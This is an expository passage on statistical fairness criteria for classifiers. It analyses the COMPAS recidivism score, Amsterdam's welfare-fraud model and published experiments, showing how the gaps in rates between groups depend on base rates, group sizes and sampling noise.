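The high figure for predictive parity is even less reassuring. When only two of the 56 people are actually positive, in 99% of the pairs with a zero gap every positive prediction in both groups is wrong. Both PPVs are then 0, which satisfies the criterion. Brzezinski and colleagues warn that class imbalance alone can make a model look fair on the two predictive parities, as in these cases.

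How often two rates are exactly equal also depends on whether their denominators share a factor. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never mind the metrics—what about the uncertainty?*, consider a test set with 20 positives and 40 negatives, where the TPR can equal the FPR in 21 ways. With one more negative, the rates can be equal in only two ways (both 0 or both 1), because 20 and 41 have no common factor. The same arithmetic applies to the TPRs of two groups. With 20 actual positives in one group and 40 in the other, the TPRs match in 21 of 861 combinations, or 2.4%. With 20 and 41, they match in 2 of 882, or 0.2%. One extra person makes a zero gap about ten times rarer without making any model less fair, which is a good reason to allow a small gap when judging real systems.

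A rate is undefined when its denominator is zero. For a single group of n people, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) count (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 possible matrices in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*. The TPR, FPR, PPV and NPV are each undefined in n + 1 of them, while the selection rate and accuracy are always defined. The undefined share for each of the four rates is therefore 6/[(n + 2)(n + 3)], which is 0.6% for a group of 28 but 30% for a group of two. Extreme group ratios produce so many undefined gaps because a gap needs a rate from both groups, and the smaller group's rate is often undefined.

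Treatment equality's ratio, FN/FP, is undefined in 435 of the 4,495 possible matrices for a group of 28, or 9.7%. The equivalent share, FN/(FN + FP), is undefined in only 0.6%, the same as the TPR.

### Equal distributions are not equal criteria

Two criteria with the same distribution of gaps have the same number of zero gaps, but not necessarily for the same classifiers. For example, the hand count includes Rivas and Frank's extreme case, a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. This classifier meets statistical parity but fails accuracy equality by the largest possible margin.

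Only 9 of the 19 pairs that satisfy statistical parity also satisfy accuracy equality, and in those 9 the two groups' matrices are identical. Equal opportunity and predictive equality each hold in 27 pairs, and both hold in 9.

A model can also be equally accurate for every group but flag the groups at different rates. Grazioso and colleagues describe a medical triage model that is 85% accurate for every group. In one group, all its errors are unnecessary referrals of routine cases, and in another they are all missed emergencies. A two-class version could have 100 patients in each group, 30 of them ill. If the model's only errors are 15 false positives in one group and 15 false negatives in the other, its accuracy is 0.85 in both, but it flags 45% of the first group and 15% of the second.

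An auditor therefore cannot conclude from the histograms that accuracy equality can replace statistical parity, because the histograms show how a criterion behaves over a large collection of matrices and an audit concerns only one pair.

### Is every matrix equally likely?

Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that treating every matrix as equally likely is a strong assumption, and they defend it on three grounds. First, it requires fewer assumptions than any particular model of how classifiers behave. Second, standards for a good enough classifier vary, and people working with rare classes often accept lower overall accuracy to find more rare cases. Third, a classifier that processes a continuous stream of data can be mostly wrong for a while after the data change. They suggest that future studies vary the likelihood of each matrix.

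When each group's number of actual positives is fixed, counting every matrix once amounts to assuming that all TPRs from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and that all FPRs are too. The count includes as many models that do worse than guessing as models that do better, because every matrix has a counterpart with all predictions reversed. It also treats the two groups' rates as unrelated, although they usually come from the same model.

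Giving every matrix equal weight differs from giving each person an equal chance of every outcome. With four people, there are 35 possible matrices, and the count gives each a weight of 2.9%. If each person were instead equally likely to land in any of the four cells, the matrix with one person per cell would have a probability of 9.4%, and the matrix with four true positives would have a probability of 0.4%. For this reason, Briscoe and colleagues use weights based on individual outcomes when they model sampling from real data.

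Real matrices can also be far from the average over all possible matrices, which has a quarter of the people in each cell. For the COMPAS recidivism score, Briscoe and colleagues report 9% true positives, 33% false negatives, 5% false positives and 53% true negatives among black defendants. The corresponding shares for all other defendants together are 6%, 25%, 5% and 64%. The two groups' matrices are much closer to each other than either is to an equal split.

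Lovell and colleagues start from the same assumption of equally likely rates but update it with observed results. In one of their examples, a test of cocaine purity identified all 26 positive samples. They then regard TPRs between about 0.8 and 1 as plausible for new samples. An auditor with any data can narrow the range in the same way.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, use the count to choose a tolerance. Their fairness index compares (FP − FN)/n, the selection rate minus the base rate, between groups. They derive a limit of 0.3 from its standard deviation over all matrices. However, their appendix derives a standard deviation of about 0.32 for one group, and the difference between two independent groups would have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The limit is generous either way, and they call 0.3 an upper bound that users should tighten wherever they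 expect a model to do better than the uniform count implies, as in predicting recidivism.

Some findings depend more than others on weighting every confusion matrix equally. If the hand count includes only classifiers that are right about at least three of the four people in each group, nine pairs remain. Accuracy equality holds in five of them and statistical parity in three, so their distributions no longer match. Equal opportunity and predictive equality still hold equally often, in five pairs each. Renaming the classes does not affect accuracy, so these two criteria remain mirror images under any weighting based on accuracy alone. Exchanging false positives with true negatives can make an accurate classifier inaccurate, so the match between statistical parity and accuracy equality need not survive such a weighting.

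Brzezinski and colleagues also sorted the matrices by overall accuracy and found some gaps of zero at every level. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, because the list includes pairs of groups with equal base rates. Gaps close to zero became more common as accuracy moved away from 0.5 in either direction, because a classifier that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong has fewer ways to treat the groups differently. The increase was largest for the four criteria that use only part of a group.

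### What changes with more people

Brzezinski and colleagues note that using a total of 56 people may exaggerate how often zero gaps and undefined values occur in larger datasets. For equal opportunity, the gap is zero when the groups' TPRs are equal. If each group has k actual positives, this happens in 1 out of every k + 1 matrices. That is half of them for one actual positive and a third for two, but about 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. The chance depends on the number of actual positives, not their share of the population. If each group has 100,000 members and 1% of them are positive, each group has 1,000 actual positives, so the TPRs are equal in only about 0.1% of matrices.

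They add that the properties in their table hold for any dataset size. For equal opportunity and predictive equality, however, the imbalance ratio has less effect as the dataset grows. With many actual positives in each group, the TPRs in the count are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the distribution of gaps approaches a triangle that peaks at zero, whatever the two ratios are. About 10% of the matrices then have a gap of 0.05 or less in either direction.

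The distribution for statistical parity still depends on the base rate in large groups, because the selection rate is an average of the TPR and FPR weighted by the base rate. When two large groups have the same base rate, about 13% of matrices have a selection-rate gap within 0.05 if half the people are actually positive, and about 10% if almost nobody is. So in a large dataset, the distribution for equal opportunity varies less with the base rate than the one for statistical parity, which reverses the ranking from 56 people. The predictive parities are sensitive to the base rate at any size, since a rare outcome pushes the PPV towards 0 and the NPV towards 1 in both groups.

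The warning about equal opportunity is therefore best read as a warning about small numbers of actual positives, which are common in test sets for rare outcomes. The same researchers separately used income data to examine whether trained classifiers show the same instability.

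## Experiments with trained classifiers

Experiments with trained classifiers can show how large the gaps tend to be in practice and which of them change together. Neither the algebra nor a count of all possible matrices can show this.

### The Adult income experiment

Brzezinski and colleagues compared their count of confusion matrices with classifiers trained on the UCI Adult data, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. High income was the positive class and women were the protected group. The researchers drew samples of 1,100 people, varying either the share of high earners or the share of women across 15 values from 0.01 to 0.99 while holding the other share at 0.5. On each sample they trained six kinds of classifier with default settings: k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural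 network. They repeated this over 50 random splits, using two thirds of the people for training and the rest for testing.

The gaps in accuracy and selection rate varied least. The gap in true positive rates (TPRs) became unstable when there were few high earners, and the gap in false positive rates (FPRs) when there were few low earners. The gaps in positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) were the least stable. Changing the share of women made little difference to any of the six gaps.

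Much of this is due to the small number of high earners in the test set. When 1% of the sample had a high income, the test set contained about four, two of each sex. The decision tree found 30% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across the splits. When half the sample had a high income, it found 77%, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

The stability of the other two criteria is partly due to poor classifiers. At both extremes, k-nearest neighbours put almost everyone in the larger class. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has a selection rate of zero for both sexes, and its accuracy in each group is the share of low earners. Both gaps are then zero, although the model is useless.

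The researchers also gave men and women the same base rate in every sample. The paper's example has 55 high-earning and 55 low-earning women, and 495 high-earning and 495 low-earning men. The paper describes this sample as 10% high earners and half women, but the counts give half high earners and 10% women. In the full Adult data, men are much more likely than women to have a high income. Equal base rates remove the main source of conflict between the criteria, so the experiment tests how much each gap varies, not whether a classifier can meet several criteria on real data. Brzezinski and colleagues call for tests on more than one dataset.

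### One credit classifier, six rates

In 2018, Verma and Rubin tested a single classifier against 16 definitions of fairness. The classifier was a logistic regression on the German credit data, with sex and marital status among its inputs. The comparison covers only married or divorced applicants, and a positive prediction means good credit.

| Rate | Men | Women | Gap | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
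| Selection rate | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 | Fails |
| TPR | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 | Holds |
| FPR | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | Fails |
| PPV | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.01 | Holds |
| NPV | 0.49 | 0.63 | −0.14 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.71 | −0.03 | Holds |

These figures imply slightly different base rates, about 0.69 for men and 0.65 for women. By Chouldechova's identity, the men's FPR should then be 1.26 times the women's, and the reported ratio is 0.70/0.55 = 1.27. The classifier is therefore a real example of her theorem, since it satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity almost exactly but violates predictive equality.

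The unequal FPRs account for 0.05 of the gap in selection rates and the unequal base rates for only 0.01, although Verma and Rubin attribute the gap to the men's higher base rate. They also state that equal opportunity and statistical parity would be equivalent if the base rates were equal, but this equivalence also requires equal FPRs. With equal base rates and these FPRs, men would still receive a good prediction about 5 percentage points more often.

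They report 0.56 false negatives per false positive for men and 0.62 for women, but their other rates imply about 0.44 and 0.47. Averaging the ratio over their ten test sets could have caused the discrepancy, since an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the totals.

### Which gaps rise and fall together

Later studies trained many models and measured how strongly the gaps correlate. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, found that many fairness measures correlate strongly across algorithms and datasets.

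Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, grouped 26 fairness measures by their correlations. They used seven datasets and trained a logistic regression and two bias-corrected models 25 times on each. The gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR were in one cluster, the NPV and accuracy gaps were in a second, and the PPV gap and its corresponding ratio were in a third.

The first cluster reflects how classifiers work. If a model gives one group higher scores, more of that group's actual positives and actual negatives pass the cut-off, so its TPR, FPR and selection rate rise together. A count that gives every confusion matrix equal weight cannot reveal this pattern, because it treats the TPR and FPR as unrelated.

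Majumder and colleagues take the cluster as evidence that formulas are a poor guide, since the formula for the selection rate does not resemble those for the error rates. But the selection rate is an average of the TPR and FPR weighted by the base rate, so the algebra leads one to expect the correlation. (Their discussion also gives the TPR as 1 − FPR, when it is 1 − FNR.)

They recommend testing one measure from each cluster, but in their own results the verdict depends on which measure is chosen. With a tolerance of 0.1, the uncorrected Adult model passes on FPR but fails on TPR and selection rate, so an auditor who chose FPR as the representative would have approved it. The German credit model passes on TPR but fails on FPR and selection rate, so an auditor who chose TPR would have approved that one.

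Correlations between the measures also depend on the data and the type of model. In *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) trained 1,000 models at a time on resampled versions of four datasets, varying the mix of groups and outcomes, and repeated this 30 times for each estimate. Correlations were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models. Some of the dependence on the data follows from the formula for the selection rate. The gap in selection rates tracks the FPR gap when positives are rare and the TPR gap when they are common.

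Since FNR = 1 − TPR, closing the TPR gap also closes the FNR gap. They report instead that reducing the TPR gap makes the FNR gap worse, which they attribute to a negative correlation between the two. Their "error difference" does not measure accuracy equality, because it divides each group's errors by the size of the whole population, not of the group. Two groups with the same accuracy but different sizes therefore fail it.

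### Enforcing one criterion and measuring the rest

Majumder and colleagues also published gaps before and after correction. One method, reweighing, gives training examples different weights so that the positive outcome is equally common in both groups. The other, the Meta Fair Classifier, builds a fairness penalty into training. On the COMPAS data, the median gaps were as follows, with the group they call privileged subtracted from the other:

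| Gap | Before | After reweighing | After the Meta Fair Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −0.264 | −0.049 | −0.205 |
| TPR | −0.273 | −0.004 | −0.212 |
| FPR | −0.186 | −0.014 | −0.170 |
| PPV | −0.040 | −0.138 | −0.037 |
| NPV | 0.067 | 0.113 | 0.061 |
| Accuracy | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.042 |

The original model's positive predictions were similarly reliable for the two groups, but its error rates differed greatly between them. Reweighing nearly closed the gaps in TPR and FPR but widened the gaps in both predictive values, which is the trade-off that the impossibility theorem describes. The Meta Fair Classifier changed the error rates much less and left the predictive values almost unchanged.

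The size of the change is also roughly as expected. The paper's figures imply base rates of about 0.47 and 0.37, which look like rates of reoffending, although the paper lists not reoffending as the favourable outcome. With these base rates, exactly equal TPRs and FPRs would produce gaps of about −0.10 in PPV and 0.09 in NPV. The reported gaps are somewhat larger, partly because small differences in error rates remain. Each figure is also a separate median over 25 runs, so the figures need not be exactly consistent with one another.

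Anahideh and colleagues found the same side effect on the credit data, where reducing the gap in equalized odds made predictive parity worse. The correlation between the two measures had been only 0.02, so this effect could not have been predicted from it. In the experiments of Jiang and Dobriban, limiting the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV similarly widened the NPV gap. In these cases, the gap widened in a predictive value that the method did not control.

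*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, from September 2026, is the broadest recent test of a correction. It keeps the trained model unchanged and chooses separate cut-offs for each group, once to equalise selection rates and once to equalise TPRs and FPRs. Two of its eight evaluations use the same law school data. The next table gives the results for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. With more than two groups, the gap is between the highest and lowest groups.

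| Data | Selection-rate gap, before and after the first constraint | Equalized-odds gap, before and after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, bar exam | 0.351 → 0.030 | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.857 → 0.571 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Census income | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Health survey | 0.092 → 0.013 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| School maths grades | 0.237 → 0.215 | 0.314 → 0.114 |
| Consumer loans | 0.024 → 0.018 | 0.053 → 0.049 |
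| Farm business loans | 0.009 → 0.031 | 0.073 → 0.177 |

Across all the models, equalising selection rates reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2. It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05.

Several of the failures come from measuring gaps across very small groups. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, of whom seven are Asian and one is Native American, and these two groups determine the highest and lowest selection rates. When only groups of at least 30 people are counted, the selection-rate gap for gradient boosting falls from 0.361 to 0.200 in COMPAS and from 0.302 to 0.078 in the income data. Random forests failed because they fit their training records almost perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those records did not work on new ones. In the school data, the random forest's gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363 with the original procedure but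 fell to 0.007 when the cut-offs were chosen on held-out records.

The study mostly scores each constraint on the criterion it enforces, so it provides little evidence about effects on the others. On the census income data, however, equalising TPRs and FPRs also brought selection rates closer together. With gradient boosting, five racial groups had selection rates below 0.8 times the white rate before the constraint was applied, and four of them were above that level afterwards. The ratio for Black respondents rose from 0.72 to 0.83. This fits the algebra, because differences in TPR and FPR account for two of the three parts of a selection-rate gap.

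In the school results, one constraint cut the gap it targeted by 64%, while the other cut its own by only 9%. The study presents this difference as a sign that the criteria diverge, but the figures come from two separately adjusted models, and neither shows how the other criterion changed.

In the consumer loan results, a positive prediction means default. Before the constraint, gradient boosting flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.778 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards it flagged about 40% of every quarter, and the ratio fell to 0.973. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at most half of those flags can have been correct. Observed default rates were 1.44 times as high in the lowest quarter as in the highest. Because selection rates were nearly equal, the identity SR × PPV = p × TPR implies that if TPRs were also equal, a flag would be about 1.4 times as likely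 to be correct for the lowest quarter as for the highest. The lender therefore cannot have both equal opportunity and predictive parity under this constraint.

Accuracy also fell. In the second of the two evaluations, gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy on the law school data when the constraint reduced the selection-rate gap from 0.342 to 0.014. The constraint did not cause all of that loss, because the new cut-offs also maximised balanced accuracy and the original ones did not. The study did not separate the two effects.

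### Language models as classifiers

Researchers now also test language models that read a person's record as text and predict an outcome, but they usually apply only some of these criteria. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tests language models on loan applications and compares men and women on statistical parity and equal opportunity. *Talking Trees* (2025) applies the same two criteria to decision trees that a language model builds for the Adult data, with or without an added instruction to be fair. The paper calls this a coarse first exploration.

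*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) adds equalized odds, measured as the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies general-purpose models for tabular data, uses the same three measures. Equalized odds overlaps with the second measure, the TPR gap, because it is never smaller than that gap.

None of these sets of measures includes a predictive value, so they would not show the side effect that reweighing had on COMPAS. Suppose a fairness instruction brings a model's TPR to 0.70 and its FPR to 0.20 in each of two groups, which have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The study would report a selection-rate gap of 0.10 and no gap on the other two measures, but it would not report that the PPVs were 0.78 and 0.60.

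Unlike ordinary classifiers, language models sometimes give an answer that fits neither class. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* calculates accuracy only from answers that its software could interpret. Excluding the other answers can create or hide a gap between groups. For example, a model might approve 40 of 100 applicants in each of two groups but give 20 unusable answers in one of them. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.50 if the analyst drops those answers, but both are 0.40 if the analyst counts them as refusals.

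*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) predicts which of several kinds of housing a person will receive. It compares each group's rates with the overall rate, not with another group's, which tends to make the gaps smaller for larger groups. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the people and their selection rates differ by 0.20, the larger group is 0.04 from the overall rate and the smaller one is 0.16 from it. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the smaller group would show a violation. The gaps reported in this paper are therefore not comparable with those in the other studies.

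### How much of a gap is noise

Suppose two groups have the same true rate r, and each group's rate is based on m people. The standard error of the measured gap, which is its typical size from chance alone, is

√[2r(1 − r)/m]

For a TPR of 0.8, the standard error of the TPR gap between two groups is 0.18 with 10 actual positives per group, 0.06 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. Chance fairly often produces gaps of up to about two standard errors, so with 100 actual positives per group, a model that treats the groups identically can show a gap above the usual tolerance of 0.1.

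For the predictive values, m depends on the classifier. In Majumder and colleagues' tests on German credit data, each test set had 200 people, and the uncorrected model predicted good credit for 94.5% of them, which left about 11 negative predictions across men and women. After the model was corrected by reweighing, there were about five. The median NPV gap rose from 0 to 0.5, and its interquartile range across the 25 results rose from 0.5 to 0.67. The TPR gap, which is computed from many more people, had interquartile ranges of 0.09 before reweighing and 0.04 after. Those runs have too few negative predictions to support any conclusion about negative predictive parity.

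Sampling can also make one method look better than another. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated one COMPAS model on two test sets and plotted the fairness gap against accuracy. At accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, the model appeared clearly less fair on one test set than on the other. They recommend placing confidence intervals around such curves before calling a method inferior. Friedler and colleagues found that methods for improving fairness are sensitive to how researchers split the data into training and test sets.

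*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) divides the data into several parts, tests a model on each part in turn and compares the groups' rates with a t-test. The t-test assumes independent results, but the models share much of their training data, so the test can make a gap look more certain than it is. The study's "predictive parity" also compares the share of negative predictions that are right, which is negative predictive parity.

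### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All of these experiments treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested what happens when the recorded outcome is wrong. They had scores estimating how likely each of 129,993 people was to sign up for a government service. They defined the true outcomes by applying a cut-off of 0.5 to these scores, which made 54% of white people and 12% of black people positive.

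They then added two kinds of bias to the training and test data. For label bias, they labelled white people positive if they scored at least 0.3, but black people only if they scored at least 0.7. For sample bias, they kept most of the white people with high scores and few of those with low scores. They trained a logistic regression on each version of the data and evaluated it with six fairness measures, including the gaps in TPR and FPR and the ratio of selection rates.

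In the first experiment, the researchers removed the difference in base rates by using only data on white people and assigning race at random. All six measures then correctly showed the least bias in the data without added bias. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the original base rates. All six measures indicated substantial bias even in the data without added bias, and most barely changed when the researchers added label bias.

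This is partly because the measures compared predictions with the biased labels. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would meet all six criteria except statistical parity, even though it would classify a white person with a score of 0.4 as positive and a black person with a score of 0.6 as negative.

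## Measurements from systems in use

Organisations seldom publish a confusion matrix for each group their systems assess. The best-known exception is the COMPAS reoffending score, for which journalists built the matrices from public records. A more recent exception is a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam tested and abandoned.

### COMPAS in Broward County

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, kept those scored before trial, and matched them with court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court hearings. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.

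| | Black, higher risk | Black, low risk | White, higher risk | White, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | TP 1,369 | FN 532 | TP 505 | FN 461 |
| Did not reoffend | FP 805 | TN 990 | FP 349 | TN 1,139 |

These counts give all six gaps. Each gap here is the rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants. In the last column, the positive class is "does not reoffend".

| Criterion | Rate | Black | White | Gap | Gap with classes swapped |
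|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rate | 0.588 | 0.348 | 0.240 | −0.240 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR) | 0.720 | 0.523 | 0.197 | −0.214 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate (FPR) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 0.214 | −0.197 |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.630 | 0.591 | 0.038 | −0.061 |
| Negative predictive parity | Negative predictive value (NPV) | 0.650 | 0.712 | −0.061 | 0.038 |
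| Accuracy equality | Accuracy | 0.638 | 0.670 | −0.032 | −0.032 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, COMPAS fails the first three criteria and passes the other three.

ProPublica's charge concerned the first kind of failure. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and defended the score on the basis of predictive parity. A higher-risk label was right about 63% of the time for black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of these labels were right in both groups, but replied that the errors still affected the two groups unequally.

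That reply also says that white defendants were twice as likely to be charged with new crimes after COMPAS classed them as lower risk. Read literally, this is false, because 35% of black defendants with a low-risk label reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants with that label. "Twice" is roughly right only among defendants who reoffended, where 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had a low-risk label. The two comparisons divide the same false negatives by different totals.

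### How both sides can be right

The odds that a higher-risk label is right are the group's odds of reoffending times the ratio of its TPR to its FPR:

- for black defendants, 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70
- for white defendants, 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45

COMPAS's high-risk label was weaker evidence of reoffending for black defendants than for white defendants, because COMPAS also gave it to many black defendants who did not reoffend. But black defendants reoffended at a higher rate overall, and the two differences nearly cancel, so black and white defendants labeled high risk reoffended at similar rates. Northpointe compared these rates, while ProPublica compared the error rates that determine how strong the label is as evidence.

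By Chouldechova's identity, the different base rates alone would have made the FPR for black defendants 1.63 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, which splits into

1.91 = 1.63 × 1.38 × 0.85

The 1.38 is the ratio of the TPRs, and the 0.85 comes from the slightly higher PPV for black defendants. The impossibility theorem therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the disparity. A score with the same PPVs and equal TPRs would have had a smaller FPR gap.

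Closing the gaps in error rates would have invalidated Northpointe's defence. If COMPAS had had the same TPR and FPR for white defendants as for black defendants, its PPV for white defendants would have dropped to 0.51, and the PPV gap would have tripled to 0.12.

The selection-rate gap of 0.240 splits into 0.090 from the TPR gap, 0.117 from the FPR gap and 0.034 from the base-rate gap. A defense of the unequal labels based on black defendants' higher reoffending rate therefore directly accounts for about a seventh of the gap. The difference in base rates may also have contributed to the other two parts.

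ProPublica repeated the comparison with a stricter cut-off, counting only the high label as a prediction of reoffending. The FPRs fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap between them fell from 21 percentage points to 11, but their ratio rose from 1.9 to about 3. The stricter cut-off is therefore fairer when measured by the gap and less fair when measured by the ratio.

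COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending, which is much rarer, with base rates of 0.14 and 0.09. Its gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV are 0.21, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.04, close to those of the general score, but its accuracy gap is −0.16 instead of −0.03. When few people reoffend, accuracy depends mostly on the true negative rate, which was 82% for white defendants and 62% for black defendants. An auditor relying on accuracy equality would have passed the general score and failed the violent one, although the other four gaps are similar for both scores.

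### Swapping the classes

Treating "does not reoffend" as the positive class turns ProPublica's main finding from a failure of predictive equality into a failure of equal opportunity, but the finding itself is the same. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 55% of the black defendants and 77% of the white ones as low risk.

Northpointe's defence changes more, because predictive parity would now compare the low-risk labels, which were right for 65% of the black defendants and 71% of the white defendants who received them. That gap, −0.061, is larger than the original PPV gap and harder to attribute to chance, since it is 3.7 times its standard error, compared with 1.9 times for the PPV gap. The company's case was therefore somewhat stronger for the high-risk label, which it chose to defend, than for the low-risk label, although both gaps are small compared with the gaps in error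 rates.

The underlying data also contain errors. ProPublica found wrong matches between scores and criminal records in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted defendants by COMPAS screening date and found an important error in the two-year datasets. An error that left too many reoffenders in the data would affect some rates more than others. If the correct data had 30% fewer reoffenders in each group, removed regardless of score, the accuracy gap would double to −0.07. But TPR and FPR would not change, and the PPVs would fall to 0.54 and 0.50 with almost the same gap as before, so the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe would look much the same.

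### A calibrated score and its cut-off

Other critics of ProPublica used calibration to defend COMPAS. Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, where Bechtel worked. But Chouldechova explained that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a new example of two groups of 100 loan applicants. The model gives each applicant one of three scores. The numbers in brackets show how many applicants would repay.

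| Score | Orange | Blue | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) | 40% in both groups |
| 0.50 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) | 50% in both groups |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) | 75% in both groups |

Applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, so the model is calibrated. Its lowest score, 0.25, understates the chance of repayment, but changing it to 0.40 would fix that without affecting anything else. A lender who approves everyone with a score above 0.49 approves 60 people in each group. Of these, 40 orange applicants and 35 blue applicants would repay, so the PPV is 40/60 = 0.67 for the orange group and 35/60 = 0.58 for the blue group.

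The PPV is an average over everyone above the cut-off, and the groups have different mixes of scores there. Two thirds of the approved orange applicants have the higher score, against one third of the approved blue applicants:

- orange PPV = (20 × 0.50 + 40 × 0.75)/60 = 0.67
- blue PPV = (40 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.75)/60 = 0.58

Only one score falls below the cut-off, so the NPV is 0.60 in both groups and negative predictive parity holds. Statistical parity holds too, even though 56 orange applicants and 51 blue applicants would repay.

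Raising the cut-off to 0.55 reverses the result for two of the criteria. Only applicants with a score of 0.75 now get a loan, so the PPV is 0.75 in both groups and predictive parity holds. But the lender approves 40 orange applicants and 20 blue ones, so statistical parity fails. The scores and their calibration have not changed.

The same effect would produce gaps like those of COMPAS. ProPublica found that black defendants were spread evenly over the ten scores, while white defendants clustered at the low end. Black defendants therefore tended to have higher scores than white defendants, both among people scoring 5 or more and among people scoring 4 or less. Even if every score were perfectly calibrated, the first difference would raise black defendants' PPV and the second would lower their NPV. The observed gaps are in these directions, but the four counts per group are not enough to tell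 whether COMPAS was calibrated, because they merge the ten scores into two labels.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Applicants under investigation may have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit. The city gave journalists the model and a set of confusion matrices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several rates for the original version, which the city tested before using it on live applications.

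Each group's base rate can be calculated from the published rates. The model flagged 53.04% of applicants without Dutch nationality. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 17.68% of the group, so true positives made up the other 35.36%. The FPR was 43.88%, so applicants who did not merit investigation were 17.68/0.4388 = 40.3% of the group, and the base rate was 59.7%. The same steps give a base rate of 47.0% for Dutch applicants.

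| Rate | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Gap | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| TPR | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| PPV | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| NPV | 0.48 | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

All six gaps have the same sign as in COMPAS, and most are of similar size. In both cases the system flagged members of the group with the higher recorded base rate more often, both among people in the positive class and among people outside it. Smart Check did this without using nationality, which the city had deliberately left out along with gender and age. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and number of past addresses.

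The city chose to equalise what it called the false positive share, FP/n, which is the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags and is not one of the six criteria. On this measure the original model looked only moderately unequal, with 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged against 13.7% of Dutch applicants, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio of the FPRs was 1.7, because the FPR is calculated over innocent applicants only, and they made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. With these base rates, a model that equalised the false positive share would still flag an innocent non-Dutch applicant 1.3 times as often as an innocent Dutch one.

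To correct the model, the city changed the weights in its training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had merited investigation and more to Western ones. The false positive shares became nearly equal, but the gap in the false discovery rate (1 − PPV) grew substantially, as did the disparity between parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls the larger gap in false discovery rate mathematically guaranteed, arguing that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in FPR always increases the gap in false discovery rate, selection rate or both.

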